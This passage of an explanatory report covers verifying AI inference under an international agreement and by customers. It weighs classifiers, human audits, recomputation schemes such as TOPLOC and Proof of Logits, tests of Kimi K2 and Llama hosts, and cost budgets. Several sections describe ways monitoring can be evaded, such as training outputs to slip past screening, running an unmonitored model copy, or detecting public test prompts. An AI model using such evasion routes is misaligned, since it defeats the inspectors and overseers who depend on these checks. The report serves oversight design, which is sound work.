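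*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates lightweight inference classifiers as moderately feasible, with one to two years of development. It warns that verifying they are running properly may be difficult when the provider is the adversary. One remedy it suggests is recomputing some of the declared classifier results in a data centre that both sides trust, but outputs that evade the classifier would pass this check too.

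The inspector also has to know about every running copy of the model, because a provider could otherwise screen one copy's outputs faithfully and use another copy for prohibited work.

### Secret classifiers, human audits and approved lists

The inspector can keep its classifier secret and run it only on committed records, so the provider can't test outputs against it in advance. If the records still exist years later, the inspector can also rescreen them with a classifier that didn't exist when the provider wrote them. The inspector loses this second option if the rules let the provider delete prompts after a few days.

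Keeping the classifier secret gives limited protection, because the provider can practise on public guard models and hope that the secret one has similar blind spots. Each accusation also gives the provider a clue about what the classifier detects. The provider will object to an accusation based on a program it can't examine, so someone has to be able to read the flagged text and judge the case. The Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly says that AI should support judgements about compliance with biological weapons treaties but not make them.

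Random human audits don't depend on a classifier, so they can reveal violations that every classifier misses. Reading 3,000 exchanges at five minutes each would take 250 hours, which is feasible. But an audit of that size is likely to find violations only if they make up at least about 0.1% of traffic and the reader recognises them.

Inspection on this scale has precedents. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Scher notes that the United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and proposes resident auditors for AI companies too. These auditors could question staff about a project's purpose, which no text classifier can do.

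But the auditors would read the conversations of people nobody suspects. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for surveillance or political repression, and prefers automated monitoring that passes cases to a person only when necessary. Fewer people would then have their conversations read, but the auditors wouldn't see what the automated monitor misses.

If there is a list of approved models, the inspector doesn't have to judge each text. The inspector only has to establish that an approved model produced the output, which is a correctness check. Scher considers a list of approved models more suitable than a list of banned ones, because it is hard to show that an unfamiliar model can't do prohibited research.

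The difficulty then shifts to approving models. Developers can filter training data, train a model to refuse, or try to remove particular knowledge from it, but Scher says these methods all still have serious robustness problems. A model that is useful for ordinary programming may also be useful for AI research.

Screening against a list of approved uses works better for narrow services than for general chatbots. If a model only answers questions about train times, a classifier can flag everything else. A general chatbot has too many legitimate uses for a short list. If it handled 10 million exchanges a day and 1% were harmless but outside the list, the classifier would raise 100,000 false alarms a day.

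### Monitoring use under an international agreement

Researchers disagree about how far an agreement could rely on monitoring what models are used for. Cankaya, who is relatively optimistic, proposes randomly sampling committed records to check that a provider runs only approved models and doesn't use them for prohibited purposes. Because the audit room can run any screening program, the parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

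Scher also considers inference monitoring one of the best methods for organisations that have declared their work. Many companies already run classifiers for other prohibited uses, so he expects only a "small difficulty" in adding AI research to them. He expects a "large difficulty" in proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty on which Scher bases his analysis, gives a more cautious assessment. It says that how hard it would be to monitor inference is unclear, but that it would probably be harder than verifying training and would get harder as AI improves. A more capable model could presumably do more research from a vague request and disguise that research better.

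Both positions can be right, because they concern different steps. Sampling can give the inspector authentic records, but someone still has to detect prohibited research in them. If 1% of a provider's exchanges were prohibited research and screening detected 90% of them, about 330 random records would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If screening detected only 5%, it would take about 6,000 records. If the provider had learned to make its research look entirely ordinary, no number of records would be enough. Scher gives no estimate of this detection rate, and it can't be inferred from results for weapons or hate speech.

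Researchers could measure how often screening misses prohibited work and flags permitted work before a treaty depends on it. One team would use a model for research that the draft rules prohibit, another would use one for permitted programming, and a third would try to tell their records apart. The first team should also be allowed to train its model to evade the screening, since a real violator would. Even if the screening did well, researchers would need to repeat the test regularly as models improved.

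Monitoring also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. Testing ideas at scale takes more, but early research could easily happen on hardware inspectors haven't found. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be more effective for covert projects.

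How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. According to War on the Rocks, the number of inspections each side proposed in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks reflected how much doubt its government would tolerate, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, where verification would have required intrusive inspections. States negotiating over AI could similarly restrict which models a provider may run and leave out rules about what the models are used for until inspectors have a tested way to check compliance.

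## Checks already in use, and the cost of both together

Some companies already test whether hosts run models correctly, and many screen text for prohibited content. They mostly run these two checks separately, and the company that publishes the results often has a commercial interest in them.

### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K2 hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a test that compares other companies' copies of the model with its own service. According to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts, and customers could not easily check it. Few customers can run the model themselves, because its smallest recommended set-up for long texts takes 16 high-end GPUs.

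The test focuses on tool calls, which are model outputs that make other software do something, such as search the web. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a program that runs the test, describes two main scores. One measures how often the host's copy and Moonshot's match in when they call a tool. The other is the share of calls in the required format.

The agreement score combines two percentages. Precision, $P$, is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's copy also made. Recall, $R$, is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host's copy also made. The score is

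$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2025 some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot's service on coarse statistics of this kind. Because sampling is random, even two correctly run copies of a model will sometimes produce different outputs, so the 28–39% shortfall is not the share of answers that were wrong. EvalScope gives 73% agreement as a rough pass mark for K2 Thinking, a later version of the model.

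A low score doesn't prove that a host swapped the model either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM and sent them the test's 4,000 requests:

| Run | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 |

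The engineer found three faults. vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text. It also replaced empty messages in the prompt with a snippet of code, and it threw away usable tool calls if their labels differed slightly from the official format.

After the fixes, agreement with Moonshot's service was 83.6%, but 24% of the tool calls were still invalid. In many of these, the model called a tool that wasn't listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that vLLM lacked. The test therefore compares a host with Moonshot's entire service, including parts that don't come with the weights.

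Recomputing the answers might not have exposed any of these faults. Two of them changed the prompt before it reached the model, so a recheck that started from the recorded tokens would have matched. To catch them, a verifier would have had to check separately that the recorded tokens correctly represented the user's request. The third fault occurred after the model had finished. Behavioural tests and recomputation catch different problems, so a careful customer would want both.

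Moonshot has since released a broader test alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six parts:

| Part | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | Hosts that ignore the required temperature or top-p |
| OCRBench | Faults in handling images, in a five-minute test |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and quantization damage that only show up in long answers |
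| Tool calls | The same faults as the original test |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks |

The parameter check comes first because Moonshot traced many complaints about poor results to wrong sampling settings. The company also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. The full test took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which would cost about $480 at $2 per GPU-hour.

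Moonshot has promised a public ranking of hosts, but its announcement gives scores only for its own service, so it doesn't show whether the weakest hosts of 2025 have improved. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, but anyone can repeat all of the test except the SWE-Bench part, which is not public.

### What a public test can miss

A host can recognise a public set of prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple list of the prompts is enough for this. Keeping the prompts secret only delays the problem, because the host sees them as soon as someone runs the test.

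Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, propose two measurements that need only text from the host and probabilities from a trusted reference service. For the first, the auditor sends the same short prompt many times and counts the answers. If the reference gives answer $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the host returns it with frequency $q_i$, the difference is

$$D = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

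Suppose the reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the host's answers split 60–40. The difference gives the host a score of about 0.10. Even an honest host would score slightly above zero, because a small sample rarely matches the true percentages. Wu and colleagues therefore simulate honest samples and subtract their average score from the host's.

For the second measurement, the host writes a 500-token text. The auditor scores each token by taking its surprise and subtracting the expected surprise, which is the average under the reference's next-token distribution. In the "capital of France" example at T = 1, the expected surprise is 0.60, so "Paris", with a surprise of 0.19, scores −0.41, and "the", with 2.19, scores 1.59. In a long honest text, the scores roughly cancel out. Subtracting the expected surprise largely solves the problem that plain cross-entropy has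 with predictable and unpredictable texts, but a change in how varied the host's output is can still hide a difference.

The auditor repeats this with separate texts and looks at the worst results as well as the average, in case a host usually runs the right model but occasionally switches to a worse one. If 2% of calls go to the worse model, an agent's task that takes 50 calls has a 64% chance of reaching it at least once.

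Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to hosted DeepSeek models. Neither measurement was strongly related to accuracy on a set of hard science questions. However, on routes whose worst texts deviated strongly, success on programming tasks fell as the tasks required more use of the model. Seven routes are too few to establish the cause, and timeouts or faulty tools could also explain some failures. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a host for long tasks based on a short quiz.

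### A spot check of five Llama hosts

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tried Token-DiFR on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers requested answers at temperature zero, so they didn't need the companies' seeds or cooperation.

They first ran four versions of the model themselves, with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights. For each version they generated answers to 2,000 prompts and scored them against the 16-bit version. This showed what score to expect from each kind of compression. They then sent the same prompts to the hosts and scored about 500,000 output tokens from each.

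| Host | Result |
|---|---|
| Groq | Between the 16-bit version and the version with an 8-bit cache, consistent with its advertised precision |
| SiliconFlow | Close to the 8-bit version, as advertised |
| Cerebras | Further from the reference; used an older prompt format and system prompt |
| DeepInfra | Further from the reference; used an older prompt format and system prompt |
| Hyperbolic | Further from the reference; the researchers gave no specific explanation |

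An older system prompt is enough to change the answers, so the high scores don't show that the last three hosts served a worse model. Karvonen and colleagues think the older prompt accounts for much of the difference at Cerebras and DeepInfra, but they didn't test this by rerunning the answers with the older format.

Plain cross-entropy worked about as well as Token-DiFR here. In the earlier experiment, a host could hide a degraded model by adjusting its temperature, but it can't do this at temperature zero. It could still generate several answers and return the one that looks most normal, but this would take more compute and time.

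The check is also cheap enough for a customer to repeat every week. At a few dollars per million tokens, 500,000 output tokens cost a dollar or two per host, plus a little GPU time for scoring. The results describe only the hosts' behaviour at temperature zero in one month, and any host may have changed its set-up since.

### Networks that pay strangers for computing

Recomputation is most developed in networks that rent GPUs from strangers. These networks can't rely on a host's reputation, so they pay for work that passes a check and penalise work that fails.

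Prime Intellect has used TOPLOC in training the model INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues describe how strangers' machines generated training text, while other machines checked the fingerprints, the sampling and the data itself. The check protected the company's training data and wasn't offered to customers as a way to verify their own answers.

Ong and colleagues, who developed TOPLOC, say that checking a fingerprint can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. That speedup is plausible for a single long answer, since the earlier estimate for the law firm's summary was about 0.3 seconds to check and 21 seconds to generate for a single user. On a busy server that generates many answers at once, the saving in computing is much closer to the factor of 3–5 that Erdil estimated.

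The network doesn't have to check everything, because the hosts don't know which answers it will pick. If a host saves $g$ by cheating on an answer, the network checks a share $q$ of answers, the check catches a share $s$ of cheats and the penalty is $L$, cheating loses money on average when

$$q\,s\,L > g$$

If cheating saves a host a tenth of a cent per answer, the network checks 1% of answers and the test is perfect, a penalty of more than 10 cents makes cheating unprofitable. If the test catches only half the cheats, the penalty has to be more than 20 cents. Penalties work only if the host has something to lose, such as a deposit, and can't rejoin under a new name.

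Inference.net takes a similar approach with LOGIC, which compares probabilities instead of activations. Singh says the company has run a network of up to 10,000 GPUs, from laptops to data centres, for 18 months, and calls the method "battle-tested". The published evidence is limited to the company's test on a 3-billion-parameter model, with no figures for how many dishonest operators the check has caught in normal use.

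Ambient, which is building a blockchain network for AI inference, has a more ambitious claim. Ambient's *Proof of Logits* describes a check that works as follows:

1. The host hashes the logits behind every token it generates.
2. A validator picks a token at random and asks for its hash.
3. The validator runs the model for that token alone, with the same preceding text.
4. If the two hashes match, the validator accepts the whole answer.

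Ambient compares one token of checking with 4,000 tokens of generation and puts the overhead below 0.1%. This leaves out most of the work, because the validator must first process everything before the token it checks. With a 500-token prompt, and prefill four times as efficient per token as generation, checking a random token in a 4,000-token answer would take on average about 15% as much computing as generating the answer. Using the host's stored cache would avoid this work, but the validator can't trust it. A network can still keep the overhead below 0.1% by checking fewer than one answer in 150.

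A single token also says little about the rest if the host cheated only part of the time.

The scheme also depends on different chips producing exactly the same hash. Ambient says it converts the logits into a form that doesn't depend on the hardware. Simple rounding wouldn't be enough. If noise shifts a logit by 0.001 and the host rounds to the nearest 0.1, the rounded value has about a 1% chance of changing. With 100,000 logits per token, at least one rounded value would almost certainly change, which would change the hash.

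| Check | Status | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 comparison | In use; public ranking for the newer version announced | Moonshot, which competes with the hosts |
| Llama 3.1 8B spot check | One test, in November 2025 | Outside researchers |
| TOPLOC | Used in a training run | Prime Intellect, its developer |
| LOGIC | In use, according to the company | Inference.net, its developer |
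| Ambient's single-token check | On a test network; customers can't yet get the evidence | Ambient, its developer |

### Screening as a routine service

Screening for compliance is much more common than recomputing outputs. Anthropic runs classifiers on live Claude traffic. OpenAI has offered developers a free moderation service since 2022, and Microsoft and Amazon sell text screening through their cloud platforms. Developers can also download guard models, including Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's LlamaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and pay only for the computing.

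Running a guard classifier costs little. Erdil's figures put prefill for a 70-billion-parameter model at about $0.22 per million tokens, so a 4-billion-parameter guard should cost about 1.3 cents per million. On an H100 at 50% utilisation, the guard would take roughly 16 milliseconds to read a 1,000-token exchange. Network delays and queues would add to that, but users would hardly notice the classifier itself.

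General moderation services mostly cover things such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so enforcing a rule against, say, using a model for AI research would require a new classifier.

These services are a good precedent for the cost of screening all traffic, but a poor one for enforcing a rule against the provider, because the provider uses the system to check its customers. The provider also writes the policy, chooses the classifier, sets the threshold and decides what happens to flagged text. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the classifier ran on a particular answer or how many violations it missed.

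### What the law requires

No law, audit scheme or international agreement in force in 2026 appears to require an outside party to recompute or screen a provider's outputs.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission request access to a model to evaluate it. This access could support an investigation, but it isn't a routine check that particular answers came from the declared model.

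The White House accord is voluntary and has no technical standard requiring its auditors to rerun or classify outputs. The international agreement that Scher analyses is only a draft.

For now, customers have to negotiate the right to check. A contract could require the host to log seeds, commit to its records and open a random sample on request. The law firm is probably too small to get such terms from a large host, but a government department or a bank might.

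### A budget for 10 million exchanges a day

The cost of running both checks depends on the service, so this example uses a fairly simple one. It combines the earlier estimates with some round numbers:

- The service runs Llama 3 70B on H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour.
- Each exchange has 500 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens.
- Prefill costs $0.22 per million tokens and generation costs four times as much, so a recheck costs 40% of the original exchange.
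- A probe reads the activations from every exchange as the model runs.
- The probe passes 5.5% of exchanges to a 4-billion-parameter guard model, which applies one rule.
- After both classifiers, 0.05% of exchanges remain flagged, which is 5,000 a day.
- A person takes five minutes to review a flag and costs $30 an hour.
- The log takes four bytes per token, or 40 gigabytes a day.

Serving the model would cost about $5,500 a day, equivalent to about 115 H100s running around the clock. The checks would add the following:

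| Item | Daily cost with 1% recomputed | Daily cost with 100% recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the log | $1 | $1 |
| Recomputing answers | $22 | $2,200 |
| Probe on every exchange | Under $1 | Under $1 |
| Guard model on 5.5% | $7 | $7 |
| People reviewing 5,000 flags | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| **Total** | **About $12,530** | **About $14,710** |

Human review costs more than twice as much as serving the model. It makes up nearly all of the checks' total cost when the provider recomputes 1% of answers, and 85% when it recomputes every answer.

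The slower classifier from the earlier example would cut this cost by reducing 5,000 flags to 58. Running it costs about $3 a day if a 70-billion-parameter model reads each flagged exchange and writes 500 tokens of reasoning. Reviewing the remaining 58 flags costs about $145.

| How the provider handles flags | Total with 1% recomputed | Total with 100% recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| People review all 5,000 | $12,530 (228% of the serving cost) | $14,710 (267%) |
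| A slower classifier goes first | $178 (3%) | $2,356 (43%) |

Human review is still the largest part of the total in the 3% case. With full recomputation and a slower classifier, recomputation accounts for 93% of the total.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. At HaloGuard 2.0's error rates, reviewing the roughly 600,000 false alarms a day would take 50,000 hours and cost $1.5 million. A provider would never do this, so a classifier with that error rate could only be used as an early stage of screening or to block answers automatically.

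Recomputing 1% of outputs is already more than the provider needs for a general check. It gives 100,000 rechecks a day, enough for a separate sample of 3,000 from each of 33 combinations of model, chip and software. Each sample costs about 66 cents.

A laboratory that recomputes every answer before releasing it also has to deal with false alarms. If the test flagged 1% of honest answers, the laboratory would have to regenerate and recheck 100,000 a day. This computing would cost only about $77, but users would have to wait for each complete answer because the laboratory couldn't stream it.

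Longer prompts raise the cost of recomputation. With 5,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens, serving the model would cost $15,400 a day. Rechecking everything would cost $12,100 a day, and rechecking 1% would cost $121.

These figures also assume that the software already exists and that the chips are kept busy. One engineer paid $100 an hour to maintain the system would cost $800 for an eight-hour day, over four times the total in the 3% case. A provider would probably need several engineers, along with people to investigate mismatches and adjust the thresholds after each update.

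An inspector would spend far more on guards, network taps, secure buildings and staff than on computing. If three clusters in an audit room each recomputed 1% of the answers, the computing would cost $66 a day instead of $22, so rechecking fewer answers would save the inspector very little.
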